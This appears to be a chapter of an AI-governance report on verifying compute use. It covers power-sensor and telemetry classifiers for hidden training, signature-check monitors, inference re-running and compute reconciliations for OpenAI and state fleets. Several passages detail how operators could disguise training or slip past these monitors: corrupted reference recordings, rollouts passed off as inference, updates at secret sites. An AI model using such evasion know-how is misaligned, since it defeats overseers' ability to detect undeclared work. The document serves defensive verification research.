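### Tests of classifiers

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current during the weight update, because the chip then waits mostly on memory.

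*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, it distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. The method worked less well on unfamiliar hardware. Classifiers trained on data from one type of data-centre chip stayed above 90% on other data-centre chips, but those trained on data from consumer cards often fell below 50%.

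An operator can try to disguise training by changing how it runs or mixing it with other work, which usually slows the training. Both studies tested their classifiers on kinds of disguise the classifiers had not learned from.

| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of disguise tested | 4 | 20 |
| Typical detection | At least 99% for three of the four | 92% on average |
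| Hardest disguise | 48–88% | 43% |

Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that looks for the brief drop in current during a weight update, which raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%. The disguises in their tests cut training throughput by 28% to 69%. If the updates in the small agent run slowed by as much, they would take 250,000 to 590,000 chip-hours instead of 180,000. Even the higher figure is less than 0.03% of the capacity of a million H100s over 90 days, so the extra chip time would not make the run visible in the balance.

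False alarms are a serious problem at that scale. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mislabelled about 3% of other work as training. If 400,000 of a million chips were serving users, it would wrongly flag about 12,000 of them at any time, while the updates for the small run, spread over 90 days, would occupy only 83 chips. Repeated readings would probably help little, because legitimate work that resembles training will keep resembling it.

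Rahman and Tajdari assume that the chips are tamper-resistant. Gargiulo and Kulp's external sensor doesn't require this, but the verifier needs physical access to the chips and probably has to guard the equipment continuously.

Kimpson found that classifiers may not carry over well to another experiment. He fitted two to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and applied them to his own. The one fitted to examples of disguised training wrongly flagged every window in which the chip was really processing prompts. The other rarely made this mistake but completely missed one hidden training run. Differences in recording equipment may partly explain these errors.

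### A signature check on one chip

Kimpson's own method, which caught all 188 hidden episodes mentioned at the start, is a signature check. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and fitted a model only to recordings of permitted work (reading prompts, writing tokens and standing idle). The model scores each five-second window by how much it differs from this work. He set the threshold so that 5% of windows in a separate set of permitted recordings exceed it. The monitor raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows are above the threshold.

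The check flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing training, including training hidden in five ways. The 188 episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was three seconds. In 47 of them, an alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as detected because the monitor usually raised no alarm between episodes.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The chip generated tokens for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms in that time, but the test was so short that the true rate during generation could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours would produce about 114 an hour on the example cluster, so inspectors would probably have to investigate only chips with repeated or long alarms.

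An alarm means the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. The monitor's alarm was on for 99.8% of the time the chip ran programs unrelated to AI. The monitor also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so produced no new model. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards.

#### Corrupted reference recordings

The monitor compares all its later observations with recordings of permitted work. Kimpson changed these recordings in several ways to see how the check would fail.

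| Fault in the reference | Effect | Warning to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Idle time missing from every recording | Alarm during 99.97% of idle time | Constant alarms |
| Idle time missing from the model but used to set the threshold | All 188 episodes missed | None, unless the verifier tests the monitor with known training |
| Training in about 5% of the recordings that set the threshold | The hidden run most similar to declared work missed | None, and a test with ordinary training still raises an alarm |

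The absence of alarms therefore doesn't show whether a monitor works. Kimpson recommends that inspectors control the reference recording so that the developer cannot train during it, and that they test the monitor with hidden training that closely resembles declared work. They should also record on several days, because in one exploratory test, a monitor using a short reference from a single day flagged 29% of honest token-writing on other days.

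### Whether rollouts would register

These experiments are much smaller than the workloads that would need checking. Kimpson's model has 168 million weights, about one six-thousandth as many as the model Cursor trained as a coding agent. It ran on a single chip, whereas large models run across many chips that exchange data constantly. A developer that serves many models under changing demand would also have far more workloads to declare.

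A more basic limitation is how these classifiers define training. Kimpson counts a window as training only if it contains a complete weight update, and every training trace in Gargiulo and Kulp's collection contains one. Rahman and Tajdari group their 867 training runs into supervised, distributed, fine-tuning and disguised runs, with no group for reinforcement learning. A chip that generates rollouts for reinforcement learning makes no weight updates, so these classifiers have no basis for labeling its work as training.

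A signature check would probably accept rollouts too, because its reference includes generating tokens with a declared model. In the small agent run, it might identify the 180,000 chip-hours of updates but leave the 360,000 chip-hours of rollouts counted as inference.

Rollouts might still differ somewhat from customer traffic, since they can be unusually long and many may start from the same task. A check against a narrow reference might flag these differences, but it would also flag honest customers who use the model in unusual ways. Adding those customers' work to the reference would also make the check less likely to flag rollouts. Nobody has yet published a test of how well a sensor can separate rollouts from customer traffic.

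Finding the updates could be enough, since they would lead an investigator to the rest of the run, but the verifier would need sensors on every chip that might perform them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* explores the cheaper method of looking for the rhythm of training steps in a whole facility's power draw. Its evidence comes from simulated power traces of one large workload running alongside smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. Updates on 83 chips would resemble the smaller jobs.

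### Re-running a sample of declared inference

A verifier can also examine what the chips received and produced. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya (2026) combines recording network traffic with re-running computations. The recording method builds on *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which he co-wrote.

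1. Devices on the cluster's network links compute hashes of all traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The developer keeps the traffic, along with a list of which requests it contains.
3. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the developer supplies the matching data to a sealed computing facility on its own site.
4. Computers in the facility check the data against the hashes, run the same requests through the same model and compare the outputs.
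5. The facility reports whether the work complied with the rules, without releasing the text or the model.

A developer that cannot supply matching data fails the check. If the data match but the output differs, the verifier investigates, because the developer may have misdescribed the work or there may be a technical fault.

Re-running also helps with the original accounting problem. The records show how many requests the chips processed together, which a verifier could use to estimate how many chip-hours the requests needed. In the month with hidden training, the estimate should come to about 190,000 rather than 290,000. Cankaya suggests this kind of comparison, between tokens produced and hardware capacity, but leaves the method to work others were still preparing.

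#### What the system requires

The scheme works only if the cluster has no other connection to the outside. Guards or cameras would watch who enters the data centre and what they touch, and sensors would listen for hidden radio or acoustic signals. Nearly all outgoing traffic would have to be reproducible from the incoming traffic. Cankaya asks engineers how feasible this is, because the links also carry remote logins, file transfers and other traffic unrelated to inference.

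To reproduce an output exactly, the developer must record the chip model, the weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests the chips processed together in each pass. Only the last changes during normal serving. The facility would contain three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. It would release a result only if all three agreed, so neither side would have to trust the other's computers. Cankaya expects the system to be politically acceptable only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

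*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes a related check that tolerates small differences. The developer must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts a randomly chosen output well. The better the prediction, the less room the output has to carry hidden results. A secretly trained model with 100 billion one-byte weights, for example, would need 100 gigabytes of this room to leave the site. This limit does not block rollouts, because their useful result is the text itself, which a permitted model can predict.

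#### Applying it to rollouts

Re-running declared inference can expose hidden rollouts. The chips that generate rollouts regularly receive new weights, so an undeclared training run uses a series of models that the developer has not declared. If the developer claims that the declared model wrote the text, the re-run should give a different output. If it supplies the real weights, the verifier sees an unlisted model. The weight transfers would also cross the monitored links, and each of Cursor's transfers was roughly 100,000 times the size of a 10,000-token text request.

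The method would miss some training. A developer could generate every attempt with the unchanged declared model and train on the results elsewhere, although the attempts would not improve as training progressed. A developer that trains on customers' reactions, as Cursor does, could also declare every version honestly. In both cases the outputs would match the declared model, so the verifier would have to judge their content.

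Cankaya would have AI inspectors do part of this work by reading the sampled data inside the sealed facility. Sixteen attempts at the same task in an imitation office program might suggest training, but a developer testing a finished product could produce the same records. Customers' ordinary traffic may contain no visible sign of a violation, because the violation is what the developer later does with the text.

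The sample would also have to be large. On a fleet of a million H100s with 40% of its chip-hours in inference, the small run's rollouts would make up about 0.04% of inference chip-hours over 90 days. The verifier would need about 7,200 samples, weighted by chip-hours, for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of those rollouts, by the earlier sampling formula.

#### Objections and replies

One commenter on Cankaya's paper argued that exact re-running demands much more than the paper implies, because a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software would prevent it. Developers would then have a reason to move serious work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that developers want this stability for reinforcement learning anyway. The commenter accepted this for inference but maintained that training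 is harder, since each step depends on the one before. Cankaya would start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready.

The same commenter also worried that a violator could keep its activity within the AI inspectors' normal range of errors and let the verifier get used to ignoring repeated false alarms. This concern applies strongly to rollouts because honest testing closely resembles them. The paper calls for trials to learn the typical causes of false alarms and for an agreed procedure for investigating them, but does not design that procedure.

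Another commenter asked whether the system would forbid training across several data centres. Cankaya treated this as unusual and suggested randomly sampling the links between sites. This may be less unusual for reinforcement learning, since Cursor already spread its work over several regions.

Another objection was that unless the verifier has a trusted way to track chips, a state could build data centres in secret. Cankaya agreed but left the problem outside the design. In the small agent run, 83 H100s at a secret site could perform all the updates in 90 days, while the monitored data centres generated the rollouts, which would be declared as inference.

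## A reconciliation worked through for OpenAI in 2025

Re-running inference and putting sensors on chips both require access to a data centre. Without access, a verifier has only public figures. OpenAI is the best developer to test these figures on because, according to Epoch AI, it is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its total capacity, measured in electrical power, over several years.

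The calculation below is a test of the method. OpenAI has made no declaration to a verifier, so its "declared" uses come from press reports and outside estimates, and compute that these sources don't account for is not evidence of a violation. The average fleet size, chip-hours, prices per hour and detection thresholds are calculated from published figures and do not appear in any source.

### The fleet

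OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the company's compute grew from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI’s 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise*. Epoch AI converts these year-end figures into numbers of chips.

| End of year | Power disclosed by OpenAI | Epoch AI's median estimate (H100e) | H100e per MW (arithmetic) |
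|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 917 |

Power roughly tripled each year, but compute roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. OpenAI does not publish its chip mix. Epoch AI assumes that the company mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so the chips it added each year resembled what Nvidia had sold slightly earlier.

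The 90% interval for the end of 2025 runs from 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that such intervals come from drawing the uncertain inputs at random many times and taking the middle 90% of the results. Four inputs matter most for OpenAI:

- **What the power figure covers.** Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power. If it meant the power of whole facilities, the fleet would be up to about 30% smaller.
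- **Whether the figure is right.** True power could be 10% lower or 20% higher than OpenAI disclosed.
- **Power used outside the AI servers.** Networking and other equipment could add nothing or as much as 35%.
- **The delay between sale and use.** A delay of half a quarter to two quarters changes the share of Blackwell chips, which alone could make the estimate 17% too high or 16% too low.

Rounding matters less, because an error of 50 MW is under 3% of 1.9 GW. The estimate probably leaves out the Microsoft chips that serve Azure customers, which should be counted in Microsoft's balance.

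### From a year-end fleet to a year of chip-hours

OpenAI ended 2025 with over four times the compute it had at the start, so multiplying the December fleet by a full year would greatly overstate its chip-hours. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate, its average size follows from the two year-end figures, where ln is the natural logarithm:

> average fleet = (1,743,000 − 386,000) ÷ ln(1,743,000 ÷ 386,000) ≈ 900,000 H100e
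>
> chip-hours = 900,000 × 8,760 ≈ 7.9 billion H100e-hours

Growth was probably less smooth than this. The total would be 9.3 billion if the fleet grew by the same number of chips each month, and 6.4 billion if it stayed flat until July and then grew steadily.

The year's spending gives a second estimate. Epoch AI uses reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion for 2025. In testimony, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its expected compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion. Epoch AI describes that as triple the 2025 figure, which implies about $16.7 billion for 2025. Dividing either amount by 7.9 billion H100e-hours gives about $2.1 per H100e-hour.

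That price is believable, but so are many others. At market rates of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, $16.3 billion would buy between 5.4 billion and 10.9 billion chip-hours. Epoch AI's power-based intervals for the two year-ends imply 5.7 to 9.9 billion chip-hours, if the errors at both dates go in the same direction. That range lies entirely within the first, so the price check cannot rule out any part of the power estimate. It would catch only a gross error, such as an average fleet of 300,000 H100e, which would imply a price of about $6.20 an hour.

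Epoch AI also worked backwards from spending to chips. For the end of 2025 it got 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million from power. For the end of 2024 it got 506,000, almost a third more than the power method gave, so the close match for 2025 may be partly luck.

Prices under long contracts can also be lower than those above. Survey prices from August 2025, which Epoch AI uses for Meta's cloud deals, come to $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. At those rates OpenAI's spending would have bought 10.2 to 12.5 billion chip-hours, more than the top of the power-based range. The difference could come from older contracts at higher prices, charges for storage and ordinary servers, or a fleet larger than the disclosed power suggests. Public figures are not enough to tell which.

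#### A larger bill in the accounts

Leaked accounts suggest that the $16.3 billion spending figure for all cloud providers is too low. OpenAI paid Microsoft alone $17.2 billion in 2025, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which cites audited documents that the Financial Times verified. Epoch AI also lists Oracle and CoreWeave among OpenAI's main suppliers. Some of the money paid to Microsoft may have been for things other than chips. OpenAI has not published audited accounts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

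If the fleet estimate is right, each extra $1 billion of spending raises the implied price by about 13 cents an hour. A total bill of $22 billion would imply about $2.80 an hour, still an ordinary market rate, so a verifier comparing power with spending would have no reason to question it. At $2.10 an hour, the extra $5.7 billion would buy about 2.7 billion chip-hours, enough for 25 of the large reinforcement learning runs in the earlier example, at 108 million chip-hours each.

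Estimating the fleet from the company's servers, as was done for Meta, would not work for OpenAI because it owns so little equipment. Its capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 was $46 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*, which would buy about 1,800 H100e at $25,000 each. The same article puts OpenAI's purchase commitments at around $665 billion, most of it for compute that it will rent in later years.

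There is little outside evidence. Nvidia said in its annual report that a meaningful amount of its revenue came from an "AI research and deployment company" buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, but Nvidia gave no amount. The power figures came from OpenAI, and the spending figures probably did too, so a company that wanted to hide part of its fleet could understate both.

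### What the chips did

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D. The next step is to subtract the compute that outsiders can tie to a named product or model. The table converts dollars into chip-hours at $2.07 per chip-hour, the price implied by the $16.3 billion figure.

| Entry | Spending | H100e-hours | Share of fleet | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
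| Whole fleet | $16.3bn | 7.89bn | 100% | Reported spending; arithmetic for hours |
| Inference while GPT-5 led the range | $4.0bn | 1.94bn | 25% | Sevilla and colleagues; arithmetic for hours |
| Inference in the rest of the year | $4.2bn | 2.01bn | 25% | Arithmetic: half the fleet, less the row above |
| Final training runs | $0.8bn | 0.39bn | 5% | Assumption: a tenth of R&D compute, as in 2024 |
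| Left over | $7.3bn | 3.55bn | 45% | Arithmetic |

The two inference rows are not independent evidence, because Sevilla and colleagues derived their figure from a share of the year's total. The timing does fit, since OpenAI earned about 47% of its 2025 revenue in the 127 days of the GPT-5 period and, assuming smooth growth, those days contain about 48% of the year's chip-hours.

The last row equals the compute that 405,000 H100s would supply in a year, nearly four times OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2023. Most of it presumably went into experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, as in 2024. But public data contain no separate figure for any of these, so the table can only include research in what remains after the other subtractions. Any compute used by an undeclared agent would be in the same row.

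#### Disagreement over the even split

The accounts divide the spending differently. Of the money OpenAI paid Microsoft, Zitron lists $10.59 billion under research and development, $6.05 billion under cost of revenue and $0.53 billion under sales and marketing. If the last two are inference, inference made up only 38% of the total.

The leaked Azure documents described earlier show $8.67 billion of inference spending in the first nine months of 2025. If the fourth quarter cost as much as the third, inference came to $12.3 billion for the year, or 72% of everything Microsoft received. The two sets of documents are consistent only if OpenAI booked a lot of inference as research, or if the documents measure different things. Booking free users' inference under sales and marketing doesn't explain the difference, because Microsoft received so little under that heading.

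| Inference share of compute | Left over, share of fleet | Left over, H100e-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 38% (accounts) | 56% | 4.39bn |
| 50% (Epoch AI) | 45% | 3.55bn |
| 72% (Azure documents) | 26% | 2.02bn |

These rows apply Microsoft's split to the whole fleet, including chips from other suppliers. The first and last rows differ by about 2.4 billion chip-hours, enough for 22 large reinforcement learning runs. A verifier would have to establish what OpenAI's accountants meant by "research" before any figure for the leftover compute was useful.

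### The detection threshold

The 90% interval for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is 934,000 H100e wide, which sets the detection threshold. That is 54% of the median and about nine times the whole 2023 fleet. That many chips could finish the large agent run in under five days and the small one (540,000 chip-hours) in about 35 minutes.

This counts only the uncertainty about the fleet. To include uncertainty about how the chips were used, suppose OpenAI had declared that half its chip-hours went to inference and half to training and research, with idle time counted in those halves. The verifier would need an independent estimate of each entry. The third column below gives standard errors derived from the public ranges for the fleet (5.7 to 9.9 billion hours) and for inference (38% to 72%). The fourth contains assumptions about what an inspector with legal access might achieve.

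| Entry (fleet = 100) | Declared | Standard error, public data | Standard error, inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 100 | 16.3 | 1 |
| Inference | 50 | 10.2 | 5 |
| Training and research | 50 | No estimate | 5 |
| Combined error | | At least 19.2 | 7.1 |
| **Detection threshold** | | **At least 63%** | **23%** |

With public data the threshold is 63%, which is larger than the entire leftover share of 45%. If OpenAI had declared its inference and its final training runs but no other research, the resulting 45% gap would set off an alarm only about three times in four, even though no frontier developer could work without research. The 63% is a minimum because it leaves out how the fleet grew during the year and any error in the research figure.

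### With meters and contracts

The inspector's column assumes access to metered token logs, job logs, electricity meters at the sites and cloud contracts that list the chips. The fleet error falls to 1% because the inspector no longer needs to infer the number of chips from power use. Inference and research each still have an error of 10% of their own size, because the inspector has to judge how many chip-hours the logged work should have taken. The meters help test claims about idle chips.

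The 23% threshold is about 1.9 billion H100e-hours, or 211,000 H100e running all year. OpenAI could have hidden the use of a fleet twice the size of its 2023 fleet below that threshold. The large agent run on a declared base model would take 1.4% of the year's chip-hours. Including experiments, the programme would take 6% to 14%, still well below the threshold. To detect the 6% case reliably, the inspector would have to measure inference and research to within about 2% each. The small run would take about one chip-hour in 14,600, too few for any plausible improvement in these estimates to reveal it.

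The cloud providers' delivery logs, which record the chips each provider made available to OpenAI and for which hours, would narrow the result more than any other record. Adding only these logs to the public data would lower the threshold from at least 63% to at least 34%, whereas adding only token logs would lower it to about 56%. The delivery logs would replace several guesses, including what OpenAI meant by 1.9 GW, which chips it rented, how long they took to install and what an hour cost. They also come from the providers rather than from OpenAI. Comparing them across providers would show whether the $17.2 billion paid to Microsoft bought more chips than the power figure implies.

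Once the inspector had the delivery log, the most useful record to add would be OpenAI's own job log. The delivery log does not record what the chips did, and research is the largest entry that no customer, supplier or published account can confirm.

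## State-owned and military compute

A defence ministry that trains models has job logs, as OpenAI does, but it can classify them. Most of the public evidence used for OpenAI has no equivalent for a ministry. The table covers each entry in the balance.

| Entry | Evidence from a company | Evidence from a ministry, armed force or state laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | Server assets, invoices, cloud contracts | Some procurement notices, and budget lines that may be classified |
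| Inference | Revenue, token logs, customers' confirmations | Usually none, because the users are the state's own staff |
| Training | Size of released models | None if the model stays secret |
| Research | Job logs, employees' accounts | Job logs, but secrecy laws bind the staff |
| Idle and lost time | Utility bills, scheduler logs | No utility bill if the site generates its own power |

A state can also move chips from one of its bodies to another without a sale, so there is no price from which to estimate how many moved. An army's own cluster has no published accounts, but some state-owned companies do. China's three large telecom operators, for example, are state-controlled and sell cloud services, and they publish audited accounts because their shares are listed.

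### What governments publish

American government systems range from openly announced to secret. In July 2026 the Naval Postgraduate School launched an Nvidia GB300 system for weather modelling, cybersecurity, and oceanic and operations research (Edwards, 2026, *NPS Unveils NVIDIA-Built AI Supercomputer*). One GB300 rack equals about 180 H100e. El Capitan, at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore laboratory, is far larger, with about 44,000 AMD processors. The laboratory publishes the hardware but uses the machine mainly for classified simulations of nuclear weapons, so an outsider can fill in El Capitan's fleet entry but not its other entries.

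Budgets are less detailed. The White House requested $59.2 billion for the Space Force for fiscal 2027, up from $26.1 billion. More than 75% of the increase is for classified activities and a few named missions such as missile warning, according to Defense Daily's *Aerospace Report Examines Defense And Space Growth In FY '27 Budget Request*. That is at least $24.8 billion. Spending 1% of that on AI servers at $25,000 per H100e would buy about 10,000 H100e, enough to finish the small agent run from the earlier example in just over two days.

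Chinese authorities publish national totals. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that in 2023 China had 14 national supercomputing centres, 633 large data centres and 60 "intelligent computing" centres, which specialise in AI. The state's East Data, West Computing programme aimed to raise national capacity to 300 EFLOPS (300 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at 32-bit precision) in 2025.

The number of chips implied by a more recent total depends heavily on the number format. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590 EFLOPS by the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s at the chip's 16-bit rate, about 800,000 at its 8-bit rate, or nearly 24 million at its 32-bit rate, which is implausible. Even if the format were known, a national total would not show which centres belong to the state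 or what they run. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on individual Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and the infrastructure is opaque.

Gulf governments mostly acquire AI compute through companies. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that governments outside the United States support. Sales to these projects made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks companies own most of the projects. Two prominent buyers are G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, or about 88,000 H100e. The licences cap one route of supply, but they do not show how many chips arrived or how each company divides its capacity between its government and other customers.

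State fleets may still be small compared with commercial ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that systems in private industry have outpaced those in government and academia. It also notes that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many owners rent out remote access.

### How many chips China has

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the compute of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. The figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that private and state-owned buyers bought through official channels. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, included more channels in its count.

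| Channel | H100e | 90% interval | Running total as a share of 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2% |
| Huawei chips | 700,000 | 560,000–1.1 million, with the next row | 6% |
| Other Chinese chipmakers | 200,000 | Included above | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 14% |
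| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** | |

The first two rows are close to Epoch AI's 5%. A newer estimate based on customs records, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that about 10% of AI compute sold since 2022 is in China, including chips made there. That is consistent with the running total once smuggled chips are included. The 14% also includes chips in other countries, so the 5% measures what Chinese companies officially own, the 10% what is in China, and the 14% what Chinese users can access.

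The estimate for rented chips has the widest range in absolute terms. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies based in China, and none would say. Its second estimate, based on the compute that Chinese models need, also came to roughly 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk claims only that the figure is right within an order of magnitude.

#### Huawei's output

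Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips equal 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year. Epoch AI worked from the supply of memory, which limits production:

- 750,000 chips with a slower type of memory, probably made in China
- 430,000 with stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory
- 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
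- 80,000 with newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory

The total agrees with a press report of Huawei's own plans, but the mix is uncertain, and smuggling of both memory and finished chips affects the result. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That implies Huawei's current production is under 0.5% of Nvidia's future output. The difference in years may explain part of the gap with Epoch AI's figure of 4%, but probably not all of it.

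A verifier who knew the number of Ascend chips would still not know their utilisation. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. If the verifier assumed an MFU typical of Nvidia chips, part of an honest training run could therefore appear unexplained.

#### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the first detailed estimate of chip smuggling. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the period to the end of 2025 and gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

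The range is that wide mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling stays hidden. Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and investigative reporting, which came to almost 300,000 H100e, about nine-tenths of it from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. It then assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling becomes public, so 300,000 alleged chips would imply 3 million smuggled ones at the lowest rate and 375,000 at the highest. After also discounting for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, Epoch AI estimates about 530,000.

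Its second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. This gives about 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted and resold, so the two methods should roughly agree, and their intervals do overlap.

The published estimates share inputs, however. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model, so their similar results only weakly confirm each other. A single case can also shift the estimates, as when ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Super Micro charges became public.

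Trade statistics are more independent. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. At the earlier server costs of $18,000 to $32,000 per H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 100,000 to 178,000 H100e. This estimate covers only one route, and smugglers may declare false values.

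The interval matters more to a verifier than the median because its width, 1.3 million H100e, is enough to complete the large agent run in about three and a half days.

### When a company works for the state

Companies also do secret work for governments, and outsiders cannot check the chip-hours declared for it. The customer that could confirm them is the ministry that classified the work. Suppose the owner of the 1,000-chip cluster attributes 100,000 of its 290,000 inference chip-hours to a classified contract. If the verifier believes this, the remainder stays at 30,000 chip-hours. If not, it rises to 130,000, or 18% of the fleet, above the 14% alarm level in the earlier example.

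Military AI contracts can also move between developers quickly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the US Defense Department was about to shift its classified work to other developers' models. A verifier would expect Anthropic's classified inference to fall and its successors' to rise, perhaps on chips in a cloud provider's separate government facilities. Without access to the contracts, the verifier could not tell a successor's new military work from a hidden training run of the same size.

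Spending on contractors can be just as hard to match to compute. Federal News Network's *Pentagon wants to spend millions on Palantir with few details* (2026) reports that a draft Pentagon memo directed up to $244 million to the data company Palantir by the end of March 2027 without naming specific programmes or contracts. A Defense Department official called the memo a routine planning directive. Most of the money presumably pays for software and staff, but at $2 per chip-hour the full sum would buy 122 million chip-hours, more than the large agent run needs.

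Excluding classified chips from a company's balance would limit the damage that secret workloads do to reconciliation. The company would list these chips by serial number and keep them on a separate network, and the government would be responsible for them. The verifier could then reconcile the rest of the fleet without having to trust claims about secret workloads. It would know how many chips were excluded, but not what ran on them. This would not work for a cloud provider that switches the same chips between commercial and classified work from hour to hour. That provider would need an auditor with a security clearance to confirm the hours.

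### What could replace commercial records

Chip production and export records are the closest substitute for a state's accounts. CNAS proposes that exporters notify the US government of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. This would help track Nvidia chips sold abroad but not Huawei's, which never cross a border. Counting Huawei's chips would require inspectors at Chinese factories, who could compare the chips leaving a plant with the memory delivered to it.

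Location checks could show whether a registered chip is still where its owner declared it. In Scher and Thiergart's version, a chip signs replies to several servers around the world, and the response times limit how far it can be from each one. They identify the chip's private key as the main weakness, because a state that extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Their low-tech alternative is for inspectors to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could start immediately, but only where a government lets the inspectors in.

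Observers can study a site by satellite without its owner's permission. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e, based on images, cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips it probably contains. Using the earlier power figures, 170 MW would run about 206,000 H100e of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the site held smuggled Blackwells, an observer who assumed it held Ascends would miss about three-fifths of its compute.

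Grid data and utility bills leave out power that a site generates itself. The US Army is offering companies land on its bases for data centres and rejects any bid that does not include its own power supply, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha (*Bị người dân khắp nơi xua đuổi, các trung tâm dữ liệu*). The tenants would be commercial, so they would still have accounts, but the army would control access to the buildings.

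### Military exemptions

These substitutes are all weak if governments refuse to apply them to military sites. Governments have reason to refuse, because what a state reveals to prove compliance may help its rivals. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off. They assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a future treaty might have to cover that work too.

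Arms control offers precedents for access without full disclosure. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The inspectors checked what left the gate but did not enter the production halls. Inspectors outside a military data centre could similarly count the chips going in and out. A missile's size helps to show whether a treaty bans it, but an AI chip looks the same whatever model it trains.

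Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the host may cover sensitive equipment before the inspectors see it. No state made such a demand in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a government with something to hide.

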